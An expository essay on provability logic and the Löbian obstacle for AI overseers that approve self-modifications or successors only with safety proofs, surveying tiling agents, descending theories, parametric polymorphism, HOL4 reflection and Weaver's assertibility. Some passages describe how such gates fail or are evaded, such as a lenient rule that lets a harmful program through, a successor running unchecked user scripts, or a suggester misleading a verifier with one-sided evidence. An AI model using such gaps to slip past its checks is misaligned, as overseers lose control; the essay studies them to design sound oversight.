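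The proof of Löb's theorem needs distribution, positive introspection, necessitation and a Löb sentence, ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). S4, S5 and KD45 have all of these except the Löb sentence (S5 derives positive introspection from its other axioms). Ahrenbach argues for adding it, because most people can understand "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and an advanced artificial agent could too. With such sentences, each logic proves Löb's axiom. In S4 and S5, applying necessitation to factivity gives □(□A → A), so by Löb's axiom the agent knows every A. In KD45, the agent believes that it doesn't believe a contradiction, so by Löb's axiom it believes one.

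This argument depends entirely on the added sentences. All the axioms of S4, S5 and KD45 hold in a model with one world, an arrow from that world to itself, and a false letter p. So does □(□p → p), but □p doesn't, so none of these logics proves Löb's axiom without the added sentences. Ahrenbach accepts that defenders could exclude Löb sentences, but he thinks this would make the logics too weak to describe human-like agents.

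He adds that many epistemic logics already contain self-reference in the form of common knowledge, where C is equivalent to "φ, and everybody knows C". This example doesn't support him, because common knowledge is harmless in the one-world model, where C is equivalent to φ. A Löb sentence, by contrast, has □ψ in the "if" part of a conditional, and defining common knowledge doesn't provide such a sentence. His conclusion does hold for an agent, such as the overseer, whose knowledge is a predicate of sentences in a theory with arithmetic.

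Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics. Both have an operator K for knowledge and an operator B for belief. Knowledge is factive and implies belief, beliefs are consistent, and neither operator has positive or negative introspection. They differ in how they connect belief to knowledge:

- In the "reasonable" version, an agent believes A only if its beliefs leave open that it knows A.
- In the "supported" version, an agent believes A only if its knowledge leaves open that it knows A. This is a weaker requirement, so the logic proves less.

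Giving up positive introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem but not the proof of Montague's. Both logics keep factivity and necessitation for knowledge, and substituting ⊥ for φ turns the Löb sentence into ψ ↔ not Kψ, which is δ. Ahrenbach introduces self-reference with the belief version of this sentence and says that K would serve just as well. Adding the K version makes both replacement logics inconsistent. S4 and S5 therefore need replacing only if we include self-referential sentences, and in that case the replacements fail too.

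Belief is more robust without introspection. Take an endless line of worlds, each with an arrow only to the next, and let δ be true at every second world. Then δ holds at a world exactly when it fails at the next, so δ ↔ not Bδ holds everywhere. Distribution, necessitation and the consistency of belief also hold. An agent can therefore have consistent beliefs even when δ is equivalent to not Bδ, provided that it lacks both factivity and introspection.

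### Knowledge as provable truth

We can keep factivity by putting truth into the definition. For each sentence φ, let "T knows φ" mean "φ, and T proves φ", or φ ∧ Prov(φ). Factivity is then trivial. Positive introspection also holds, because if φ is true and T proves φ, then by D1 T also proves Prov(φ), and hence the conjunction. T can carry out this argument itself using D3.

The logic of this notion is S4Grz, which adds one axiom to S4:

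□(□(A → □A) → A) → A

S4Grz proves a formula exactly when GL proves the translation that replaces each □B with B ∧ □B. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) credits this result to Kuznetsov and Muravitsky, Goldblatt, and Boolos. The translation amounts to giving each world in a GL model an arrow to itself. Two different worlds still can't have arrows to each other, and in finite models the axiom that S4Grz adds to S4 expresses this condition.

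Montague's theorem doesn't apply, because T has no single formula K(x) with this meaning for all sentences. Such a formula would have to express that the sentence with number x is true, and T can't define truth for its own sentences. We have to write a separate conjunction for each φ, so we can't use the fixed-point lemma to produce δ.

This reading lets designers use "know" correctly, so they can say that PA⁺ proves its false axiom but doesn't know it. It is of little use to the overseer, though. If a proposer sends only a proof of Prov(Safe(a)), the overseer still can't establish Safe(a) ∧ Prov(Safe(a)) without first establishing Safe(a), which is what it needed the proof for.

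### Naming the proof

Artemov's Logic of Proofs keeps factivity by replacing "A has a proof" with "t is a proof of A", written t:A. Here t is a term that describes how to build a proof out of other proofs. Besides the tautologies and modus ponens, the logic has these axioms:

- t:A → A (factivity)
- s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B), where s·t combines the two proofs by modus ponens
- t:A → !t:(t:A), where !t is a proof that t is a proof of A
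- s:A → (s+t):A and t:A → (s+t):A, where s+t joins two proofs into one text.

For the last axiom, a text counts as a proof of every line in it, not just the final one. The logic also has constants for proofs of the axioms. For each theorem A, we can use these constants to construct a term t such that t:A is also a theorem. This is the counterpart of necessitation.

In arithmetic, t:A becomes Prf(t, A), and factivity becomes explicit reflection, which T proves for every particular text. Montague's argument then no longer ends in a contradiction. Fix a text t and a sentence δ equivalent to "t is not a proof of δ". If t were a proof of δ, T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, t is not a proof of δ. T can verify this by checking t, and the check yields a proof s of δ. "t is not a proof of δ" and "s is a proof of δ" are compatible because s and t are different texts. The original contradiction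 arose only because K(δ) didn't specify a proof.

Artemov proved that this logic matches S4 exactly. If we replace every term in one of its theorems with □, we get a theorem of S4. Conversely, we can replace the boxes in any theorem of S4 with terms so that the result is a theorem of the Logic of Proofs. For example, S4 proves that if □A or □B, then □(A or B). The version with terms is:

(x:A or y:B) → (a·x + b·y):(A or B)

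Here a is a proof of "if A, then A or B", and b is a proof of "if B, then A or B". The conclusion contains instructions for turning whichever proof we have, of A or of B, into a proof of "A or B". In 1933 Gödel suggested that □ in a system now called S4 could stand for provability. Artemov's theorem justifies this reading if each □ stands for a particular proof or a method of constructing one, rather than for the claim that a proof exists.

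As with explicit reflection, the overseer needs the text itself, so a proof of Prov(Safe(a)) alone isn't enough.

### Machines that know their own code

A third approach keeps knowledge as an operator but limits what an agent knows about itself. William Reinhardt studied this in the 1980s in epistemic arithmetic, which adds an operator K to Peano Arithmetic. K obeys the laws of S4, and the agent knows both those laws and the axioms of Peano Arithmetic. The system is consistent because K goes in front of formulas instead of applying to their Gödel numbers.

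Now suppose that the agent is a machine, so that some program lists everything it knows. We can express the agent's knowledge of this fact in two ways:

- There is a particular program such that the agent knows that this program lists its knowledge.
- The agent knows that some program lists its knowledge, but it may not know which one.

Reinhardt proved that epistemic arithmetic is inconsistent with the agent knowing its program. He conjectured that epistemic arithmetic is consistent with the agent knowing that it has some program but not which one, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000.

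A machine that knows its own program regains the self-reference that the operator was supposed to exclude. If it knows that it knows φ exactly when program m lists the number of φ, it can apply the fixed-point lemma to "program m lists x" to get a sentence δ that it knows is equivalent to "I don't know δ". If it also knows its own factivity (that whatever it knows is true), it can derive δ by Montague's lines 1 to 4. It then knows δ, so by factivity δ is true and it doesn't know δ, which is a contradiction.

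Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, shows that a machine can know its own program if it gives up knowledge of its own factivity. For each program n, he writes down axioms that include Peano Arithmetic, distribution, positive introspection, the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n lists, and the statement that the machine knows all these axioms. Factivity isn't among them. Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own text, provides a program n that lists exactly the consequences of its own axioms. If we read "the machine knows φ" as "φ follows from these axioms", then all the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, and so is everything that follows from them. The machine is therefore factive and knows precisely which program it is, but it doesn't know that it is factive.

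The overseer is in much the same position, since T can describe the program that lists its theorems but can't prove its own soundness. Carlson's result shows another option, but it works only if the overseer can't identify its own program, which would be hard to guarantee for a system whose job is to analyse source code that people send it.

Alexander also reports that if we rank a group of machines so that no endless chain leads downwards, each machine can know the exact program of every machine in the group, including its own, and know that all the machines below it are factive. A designer could have a series of overseers in which each one knows that those below it are factive, but none could know this about itself.

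### What an overseer can mean by "certified"

| Meaning of "φ is certified" | Its logic | Does T prove "if φ is certified, then φ"? | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T proves φ | GL | Only if T proves φ | A proof in T of Prov(φ) |
| φ is true and T proves φ | S4Grz | Yes, for each φ | A proof of φ |
| The text p is a proof of φ in T | Logic of Proofs | Yes, for each p and φ | The text p |

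For a program that comes with a full proof, the log can use the last meaning. An entry would then contain the program a, the text p and the name of the theory T. Anyone who has a sound checker and believes that T is consistent can repeat the check and conclude that a is safe.

The log should use a different word, such as "provable", for a program that comes only with a proof of Prov(Safe(a)). If the overseer used the axiom Con(T) to derive Safe(a) from that, the entry should also name the axiom, because relying on it requires more than the consistency of T.

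Designers might still want the overseer to reason about its own log, and add to T a predicate Certified(x) that covers all entries. It would be natural to give this predicate the axioms Certified(φ) → φ, since the log should contain only truths, and a rule that certifies each new theorem. By Montague's theorem, T would then be inconsistent, whatever checks the overseer ran before making an entry. T would therefore prove Safe(h) for the program h that erases the backup at its first step, and the log would record h as certified.

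## Approving a successor that uses the same theory

The fourth request is for the overseer to hand its job to a new overseer b, which will also act on proofs in T. The old overseer must first establish that everything b may ever permit is safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formally modeled this problem in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action serves its goal. Building another agent is also an action, so it needs the same kind of proof. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor much like itself, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. The later post on tiling, *seeking collaborators*, describes the broader problem of when one intelligence can trust another.

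The old overseer has to reason about b in general terms because it can't predict all of b's decisions. If it could, it would hardly need b. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how to make such reasoning reliable when the successor is far more intelligent than the reasoner. Kumar (2017) notes in a set of slides that an agent faces the same difficulty with powerful peers it did not build.

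The suggester-verifier design of Fallenstein and Soares simplifies the task by dividing an agent into two parts. The suggester proposes an action and a proof, and can be as clever and opaque as we like. The verifier checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Anyone who assesses the agent can ignore the suggester, since a suggestion without a valid proof has no effect. The backup server's overseer is a verifier, and the people and programs that send it proposals are its suggesters.

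This design depends on a valid proof staying valid whatever else we learn. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky notes that the design doesn't work for agents that weigh probabilities, because new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion. A suggester could then mislead the verifier by submitting only the evidence on one side.

### The Löbian obstacle

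Safe(b) states that neither b nor any program it permits ever erases the backup, whatever people submit to b. Written out, the obvious proof of it has four lines:

1. b itself never erases the backup.
2. If b permits a program a, then b has checked a proof of Safe(a), so Prov(Safe(a)) holds.
3. For every program a, if Prov(Safe(a)) holds, then Safe(a) holds.
4. So b and every program it permits are safe, which gives Safe(b).

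T can prove lines 1 and 2 by analysing b's code. Line 3 is uniform reflection for the formula Safe(x). It has to cover all programs in one statement because nobody knows which programs b will be given. In the model of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the goal can be any statement, so their agent needs uniform reflection for "action x serves the goal". Our overseer needs less. Safe(a) is a Π1 sentence, so line 3 follows from Con(T), but T can't prove Con(T) either.

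No other argument in T would succeed, provided b accepts proofs of any length. Suppose T proved Safe(b) another way, and let h be a program that erases the backup at its first step. If T also proved Safe(h), someone could submit h with that proof, and b would permit it to erase the backup, contradicting Safe(b). This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T would prove that it has no proof of Safe(h). A theory that fails to prove some sentence is consistent, so T would also prove Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem T would be inconsistent. This inability to approve a successor that uses the same theory is called the Löbian obstacle.

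Designers might try to avoid this obstacle with a more lenient rule. Let ψ(a) mean "a is safe, or T proves ψ(a)", and let the overseer permit a when it has a proof of ψ(a). This rule permits even a harmful action h, though it is meant to accept only a proof of safety, a proof that such a proof exists, and so on. T proves Prov(ψ(h)) → ψ(h) directly from the definition of ψ, so by Löb's theorem T also proves ψ(h), and the overseer can use that proof to permit h.

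### Descending trust

An overseer can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus uniform reflection for Tₖ. (To protect the backup, adding Con(Tₖ) would be enough.) An overseer at level 10 reasons in T₁₀, which proves line 3 for T₉, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T₉. That successor can approve one at level 8, and so on for ten generations of successors. The last one reasons in T₀ and can still permit ordinary programs, but it can't approve another overseer like itself.

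Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit. The theory at level ω combines all the finite levels and proves reflection for each of them. An overseer that uses it can choose a successor at any finite level, such as one million, but each later successor must use a lower level, so the chain still ends. The same happens from any ordinal, since every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

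The successors also get weaker. An overseer at level 10 can permit a program that searches for a contradiction in T₉ and erases the backup if it finds one, but its successor at level 9 must refuse the same program. A successor may be faster and find more proofs in practice, but the set of programs it could ever approve is smaller.

### Sequences with no last theory

The countdown would never end if some infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … existed where each theory proves what an overseer needs about the next. Whether such a sequence exists depends on what each theory has to prove and on how much the theories can prove about the sequence as a whole.

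Suppose every Uₙ contains Peano Arithmetic, a program can list the axioms of each Uₙ given n, and Peano Arithmetic proves as a single theorem that for every n, Uₙ proves Con(Uₙ₊₁). Then every Uₙ is inconsistent. To see this, let φ be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and reason inside Peano Arithmetic:

1. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves φ.
2. Then each Uₙ proves φ, and so proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
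3. But each Uₙ also proves Con(Uₙ₊₁), so each Uₙ is inconsistent, which is φ.

Peano Arithmetic therefore proves Prov(φ) → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. So each Uₙ proves both that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. This rules out the obvious scheme, in which Uₙ is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Uₙ₊₁ is consistent", because in that scheme the general theorem follows from the definition.

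The argument fails if Peano Arithmetic proves the claim for each n separately but not for all n at once. The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with showing that it can, even when all the theories are sound. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a construction from a December 2013 workshop.

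One way to build such a sequence uses the set theory ZFC and the repeated consistency statements Con₁, Con₂, Con₃, … for Peano Arithmetic. Let Uₙ be Peano Arithmetic plus this axiom: if x is the smallest number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and x is greater than n, then Conₘ holds for m = x − n. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such x, so the axiom is true and Uₙ is sound. To prove Con(Uₙ₊₁), Uₙ considers two cases:

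- ZFC is consistent. Then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent too, because ZFC proves all its axioms.
- ZFC is inconsistent, and x is the smallest number of a proof of a contradiction. By checking the numbers up to n, Uₙ proves that x is greater than n. Its axiom then gives Conₘ for m = x − n, which means that Peano Arithmetic is consistent with Conₘ₋₁ (or simply consistent, if m is 1). Peano Arithmetic with Conₘ₋₁ can verify which number x is, and so proves the axiom of Uₙ₊₁. Therefore Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

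For each particular n, the check in the second case is a finite computation. To prove that the check succeeds for every n, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, which it can't do if ZFC is consistent.

These theories would let overseers protect the backup through an unlimited number of generations. The overseer in generation n can approve its successor because it reasons in Uₙ, which proves Con(Uₙ₊₁) and hence line 3 for Uₙ₊₁. The theories still get weaker, but they never fall below Peano Arithmetic. But the construction is artificial. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, such sequences generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone.

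Consistency isn't enough when the goal is more complicated than a "never" property. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore sought full reflection with the sequence of theories they introduced in 2013. Each theory Vₙ contains Peano Arithmetic and the axioms "if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then what Vₙ₊₁ proves is true", with a separate axiom for each formula. Vₙ can prove that n is not the number of such a proof, so it proves uniform reflection for Vₙ₊₁. Fallenstein points out that these theories are consistent but unsound. For example, V₀ proves that set theory is inconsistent.

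A cleverer construction couldn't repair this. If a program can list an infinite sequence of theories that contain Peano Arithmetic, and each theory proves reflection for the next, then none of them is sound. A related result holds even for sequences that no program can list, if the theories can also make statements about all sets of numbers. There is no infinite sequence of extensions of the theory ACA₀ in which each theory's theorems of the form "for every set of numbers, …" are all true and each theory proves that this holds for the next.

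### The procrastination paradox

The proof that such theories are unsound uses a sequence of agents, one for each day, that share the goal that somebody presses a button at least once. On day n, agent n presses the button unless it finds a proof in Uₙ that a later agent will press it. We idealise the agents so that each one finds such a proof whenever it exists.

Suppose that each Uₙ proves reflection for Uₙ₊₁. Then Uₙ proves that an agent after day n will press the button, by considering agent n + 1:

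- If agent n + 1 presses the button, a later agent has pressed it.
- If agent n + 1 doesn't press it, there is a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that some agent after day n + 1 will. By reflection, what Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, so some later agent will press the button.

Every agent has this proof, so none of them ever presses the button. Each Uₙ has therefore proved something false.

The theories Vₙ show that the paradox can arise without any contradiction. Agents that use these theories follow their rule correctly but never reach their goal, because each agent's proof relies on the next agent's proof and no agent ever presses the button.

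In the same way, a series of overseers whose job includes eventually making a second copy of the backup could put it off forever, each with a proof that a successor will make it. They would still keep harmful programs away from the first copy, since a consistent theory proves no false claim that something will never happen. Descending trust avoids the problem because the last overseer has no successor to leave the work to. In the sound sequence built from ZFC, Uₙ proves only that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. A consistent theory can still prove false claims that something will eventually happen, so an overseer using Uₙ can't justify putting off the copy by pointing to its successor's proof.

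### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other answer lets the successor use the same theory as its predecessor. We add to T a symbol κ for an unspecified number and call the new theory T(κ). For every formula φ(x), T(κ) has an axiom stating that if κ is greater than 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) holds. These are the only axioms specific to κ. T(κ) therefore proves a kind of reflection for itself, but with κ replaced by κ − 1 in the conclusion.

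If T is sound, the axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they hold trivially. Suppose they hold when κ is 5. Then everything T(κ) proves is true when κ is 5, so if T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(5) is true. The axioms require exactly this when κ is 6. The same argument works from any value to the next, so by induction the axioms hold for every value.

To use this theory, the designers change the overseer's rule. It now permits a program a if T(κ) proves that a is safe for κ steps, meaning that neither a nor any program it permits erases the backup within κ steps of a's start. Let b be a successor with the same rule. T(κ) can prove that b is safe for κ steps:

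1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, every program a that b permits comes with a proof in T(κ) that a is safe for κ steps. By the axioms (in a form that covers all programs at once), a is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Since a starts at least one step after b, it has run for at most κ − 1 steps when b reaches step κ. So nothing erases the backup in b's first κ steps.

The axiom lowers κ by one, which matches the one step that passes before a starts. The rule still excludes h, because "h is safe for κ steps" is false when κ is 1, and T(κ) proves only statements that are true for every value of κ. The argument for procrastinating also fails, because the agent can conclude nothing from the successor's proof if κ is 0.

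The difficulty is what κ means. An overseer that reasons in T(κ) proves that b is safe for κ steps, but it doesn't know how many steps that is and can't conclude that b is safe forever. Only the designers can conclude that, by reasoning outside the theory that the proof holds for any κ. It is hard to see how an agent could hold T(κ) as its actual view of the world.

### Model polymorphism in HOL4

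In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related idea in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which can express much more than arithmetic. They use two copies of this logic. HOL4 proves its theorems in outer HOL. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic within outer HOL, where formulas and proofs are objects that theorems can be about. The aim is to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

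Kumar and others had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, that is, in every universe of sets that interprets the symbols and satisfies the axioms. This isn't enough by itself, because if a model interpreted "safe" differently from outer HOL, the truth of "a is safe" in that model wouldn't show that a is safe.

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore construct a model in which the symbols keep their outer meanings. For each type of object, such as numbers, a function assigns every object its own set in the model, which serves as its copy. Their software then works through the formula φ from its smallest parts upwards, proving that each part's meaning in the model is the copy of its outer meaning. For instance, the meaning of "the number after x" in the model is the copy of the number after x. When the software reaches the whole formula, it has a proof that φ is true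 in the model exactly when φ holds outside. The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code and relies on about 1,000 lines of proof script.

HOL can't prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type μ has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This means that μ is uncountable, that any set smaller than μ has a power set smaller than μ, and that combining fewer than |μ| such sets gives another set smaller than μ. They prove that such a type provides a model of set theory, and hence of HOL. The software can then prove the reflection principle for any φ that doesn't mention μ, even a false one. For a false φ, the principle amounts to the claim that inner HOL doesn't prove φ.

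So far this is one step of descending trust, in which the outer proof assumes an inaccessible cardinal and the inner proof may not assume one. If the outer proof assumes two, one larger than the other, the inner proof may assume one. Model polymorphism treats all these cases together. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, along with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean that there is a chain of t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. A system accepts an update v only with a proof that for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar show that if such a proof exists, then for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

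To be safe for t + 1 updates, the current system must accept only versions that are safe for t updates. If we assume LCA(t + 1), the principle gives safety for t + 1 updates, so the current system satisfies the same condition that it imposes on its successors. Reflection reduces the number of cardinals by one, and installing the update reduces the number of remaining updates by one. Here t plays the role of κ. The method gets its name because the proof may use a slightly different model for each t.

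To conclude that the first system is safe for any number of updates, the designers must assume LCA(t) for every t. This assumption holds in some model of HOL if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption but a familiar one in set theory. ZFC, if it is consistent, doesn't prove that even one strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. These assumptions are strong for the backup server, since the sound sequence built from ZFC already supports unlimited generations and needs only the consistency of ZFC. However, Fallenstein and Kumar's method covers many kinds of safety condition and has a working implementation, though they left its use in an actual self-modifying system to future work.

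### Gödel machines and proof-carrying gates

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. It can change any part of itself, including its proof searcher.

The machine compares rewriting its code now with keeping it and continuing to search. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls this criterion underspecified. One difficulty is that under either option, the machine may later make further rewrites based on proofs it hasn't found yet. To estimate the value of those rewrites in general, it needs to know that what it will prove about utility is true, which is a form of line 3.

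*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gödel machine as the standard example of a proof-carrying gate. Such a gate accepts an update only if it comes with a certificate of improvement that passes a fixed, sound proof system. In the paper's simplest model, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if p scores 0 and q scores 1.

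No gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose p scores 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts q, the update is not an improvement, and if it rejects q, it has missed an improvement. A proof-carrying gate never accepts a bad update, so it must miss some good ones. It misses infinitely many, because a program can list all the updates that have certificates but not all the improvements. Listing all the improvements would require listing every program that never outputs 1 on input 0.

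This limitation is separate from the Löbian obstacle. It affects every automatic gate, however strong its theory, but the missed improvement in the argument is an artificial program, q, built from the gate's own code. The Löbian obstacle blocks an update that designers are likely to want. Moser and colleagues don't have to overcome the Löbian obstacle, because they keep the gate fixed and assume, from outside the proof system, that the system is sound.

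They also show that a gate that relies on tests with a time limit can accept updates that reduce the number of tasks a program solves. Their example starts with a program that solves 2k tasks correctly but too slowly to get credit for any of them. Each update makes the program fast enough to get credit for one more task but causes it to fail another task completely. The gate accepts every update, and the measured score rises from 0 to k while the number of tasks the program solves correctly falls from 2k to k.

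### Does a fixed checker make the obstacle irrelevant?

Designers could forbid the system from changing its checker. Fallenstein and Kumar describe this option for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. Each update needs a proof that the new version is safe until it next replaces itself, and a textual comparison must confirm that the new version's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is identical to the old one.

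With this rule, T doesn't have to prove line 3. The old overseer's proof covers only b's own actions, and the comparison shows that b will apply the same rule to whatever comes next. The designers reason outside T that if the first version is safe, the checker is sound, and T is consistent, then each later version is also safe. They have to make this argument only once, however many versions follow.

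If that is acceptable, research on the Löbian obstacle may seem unnecessary. A commenter under *seeking collaborators* preferred research that assumes a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the AI below it become very powerful. The first person to reply was also no longer interested in the Löbian approach, but because results about probabilistic agents looked strong enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of that kind. A later reply in the same exchange challenged the commenter's proposal on the grounds that when we don't understand an algorithm, we can't rule out inner agents with their own views about self-improvement.

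Similar questions had come up in 2013 in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One commenter proposed an AI with fixed rules for thinking and deciding but a changeable database of beliefs. It couldn't ruin itself with a foolish rewrite, but the commenter conceded that the restriction might also keep it from becoming really smart. Another pointed out that any agent that takes in information constantly changes itself. A third thought that work on one model was unlikely to matter because so many AI designs were possible. Yudkowsky replied that a simple model gives people something definite to criticise, so they can state exactly what it fails to do. Kumar takes a middle position in the slides, calling proofs about AI premature because it is still unclear what they should establish, but picking out reflective reasoning as an area where formal methods could already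 help.

With a fixed checker, the textual comparison rejects a faster version, a stronger theory and even a bug fix, so each of these changes has to go back to the designers. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a less rigid arrangement, a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level determines how the level below it works. Changes to these rules must pass through a gate, and a gate's policy can be changed only through the gate one level up.

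In Amin's example, the policy lets a change give meaning to expressions that had none, but the change must not alter existing results. The gate accepts a rule that treats a number in the position of a function as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that such a change preserves existing results. The gates' policies can change, but the Lean kernel that checks the proofs is outside the tower and stays fixed, so even this flexible design doesn't require a checker to approve its own replacement.

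For the backup server, a fixed checker is reasonable if the designers are willing to handle changes to the checker themselves. They still have to make sure b can't start programs in some other way. For example, b could keep the old replacement mechanism word for word and also run scripts that users send it. The textual comparison would not detect this, so the proof about b must show either that no script can erase the backup or that every script goes through the checker first.

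## Systems that change the logic in order to trust themselves

With a fixed checker, the designers have to argue outside T that each later version is safe. Logicians have built systems that prove something general about their own reasoning, but each either gives up one of the assumptions of Löb's theorem or proves something weaker than Prov(φ) → φ.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

An axiom that asserts a theory's own consistency is easy to write. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) describes one, which states that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms and this one. But adding such an axiom to Peano Arithmetic makes it inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The paper therefore calls a theory self-justifying only if it proves its own consistency and is actually consistent.

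The logician Dan Willard found self-justifying theories by limiting how fast numbers can grow. His theories can verify that 3 × 4 = 12, but they don't prove that every two numbers have a product. Squaring 2 n times gives a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, whereas doubling it n times gives one with only about n. A short proof that uses multiplication can therefore establish that enormous numbers exist, including numbers that encode enormous proofs.

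Löb's argument fails because these theories can't prove D2, the condition that proofs of φ → χ and φ yield a proof of χ. The versions in which addition is always defined use semantic tableaux, a proof method that refutes the negation of a sentence by breaking it into simpler parts. These proofs can't use lemmas, so joining the proofs of φ → χ and φ doesn't give a proof of χ. A proof of χ exists, but it may be so long that the theory can't prove that the number encoding it exists. Theories that use ordinary proofs, which can use lemmas, must give up more. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* reports that no natural theory of this kind can prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a successor.

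An overseer could still use such a theory to check full proofs. Willard's construction can include every Π1 theorem of Peano Arithmetic, suitably rephrased, so the overseer wouldn't have to refuse ordinary programs. But proving its own consistency doesn't let the theory approve a successor. In T + Con(T), the step from Prov(Safe(a)) to Safe(a) relied on D2 and on a proof that T can verify every computation, and a theory that limits growth can't in general supply these. For example, the theory proves that the harmful program h is not safe and that no proof ends in a contradiction. It still can't rule out a proof of Safe(h), because it can't show that such a proof would combine with the proof that h is not safe to give a contradiction.

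### Assertible instead of true

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, keeps ordinary arithmetic and weakens the conclusion instead. He adds a predicate Assert(φ), meaning that φ has a perfect rational justification. Its main axioms are:

- capture: φ → Assert(φ)
- Assert(φ → χ) → (Assert(φ) → Assert(χ))
- Assert applies to "for every n, φ(n)" exactly when it applies to every φ(n), and it distributes over "and" and "or" in the same way.

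Capture would be wrong for provability in T, since some true sentences have no proof in T. Weaver defends capture for Assert by reading his logic constructively. To assume φ is to assume a justification for it, and we can recognise a justification when we have one. He leaves out release, Assert(φ) → φ, because it would imply that every justification is sound, including any that used release itself. He also leaves out the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain Assert.

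The system has to omit both release and excluded middle. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If we assume L, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is, so L is false. By release, if L were assertible, it would be true. Since L is false, it would follow that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, a contradiction. With excluded middle, the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

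One more axiom states that all the system's other axioms are assertible. The system then proves that every sentence provable in it is assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line, using the facts that each axiom is assertible and that modus ponens preserves assertibility. The system also proves that its consistency is assertible. None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the system does not prove Prov(φ) → φ in general.

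Weaver makes the weaker conclusion useful by letting a proof of Assert(φ) permit any action that a proof of φ would permit. An overseer with this rule can permit a program a when it has a proof of Prov(Safe(a)). It can also act on a proof of "Safe(a), or Safe(a) is provable", which the reflection rule doesn't cover because there may be no proof of either half. It can also permit a if it proves that, for every n, there is a proof that a does no harm in its first n steps. As with selector proofs, this covers a program like c that searches for a contradiction in the overseer's own theory.

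Weaver shows that a simpler rule, ignoring the word "provable" wherever it appears, fails. Peano Arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable in Peano Arithmetic, then so is 0 = 1. Ignoring "provable" turns this into "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

The designers still have to trust the arithmetic they start from. Weaver proves that if this arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because the system built on PA⁺, with its false axiom, is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so an overseer using it would permit h.

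### A second agent that may reason but not act

The new rule alone doesn't let an overseer hand over its job. Suppose a successor b acts on proofs of Assert(Safe(a)) in the same system. When b permits a, the old overseer can conclude only Assert(Assert(Safe(a))), and each further handover adds another Assert.

Weaver's solution gives agent i a goal with κᵢ copies of Assert in front of it, where κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Each agent can then approve the next, and all of them reason in the same system. Natural numbers can satisfy any finite number of these equations but not all of them, since they would have to decrease forever. The system is consistent because any proof uses only finitely many of the equations, but κ₁ has no definite value. Weaver calls the construction nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes fundamentally.

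He also suggests avoiding the problem by forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only proves theorems and reports them. In the backup server example, b could be a new and much faster program that searches for safety proofs. The old overseer would have to prove in advance that b reports only theorems of their shared system. When b reports Safe(a), the old overseer infers that Safe(a) is provable and therefore assertible, and permits a without reading the proof.

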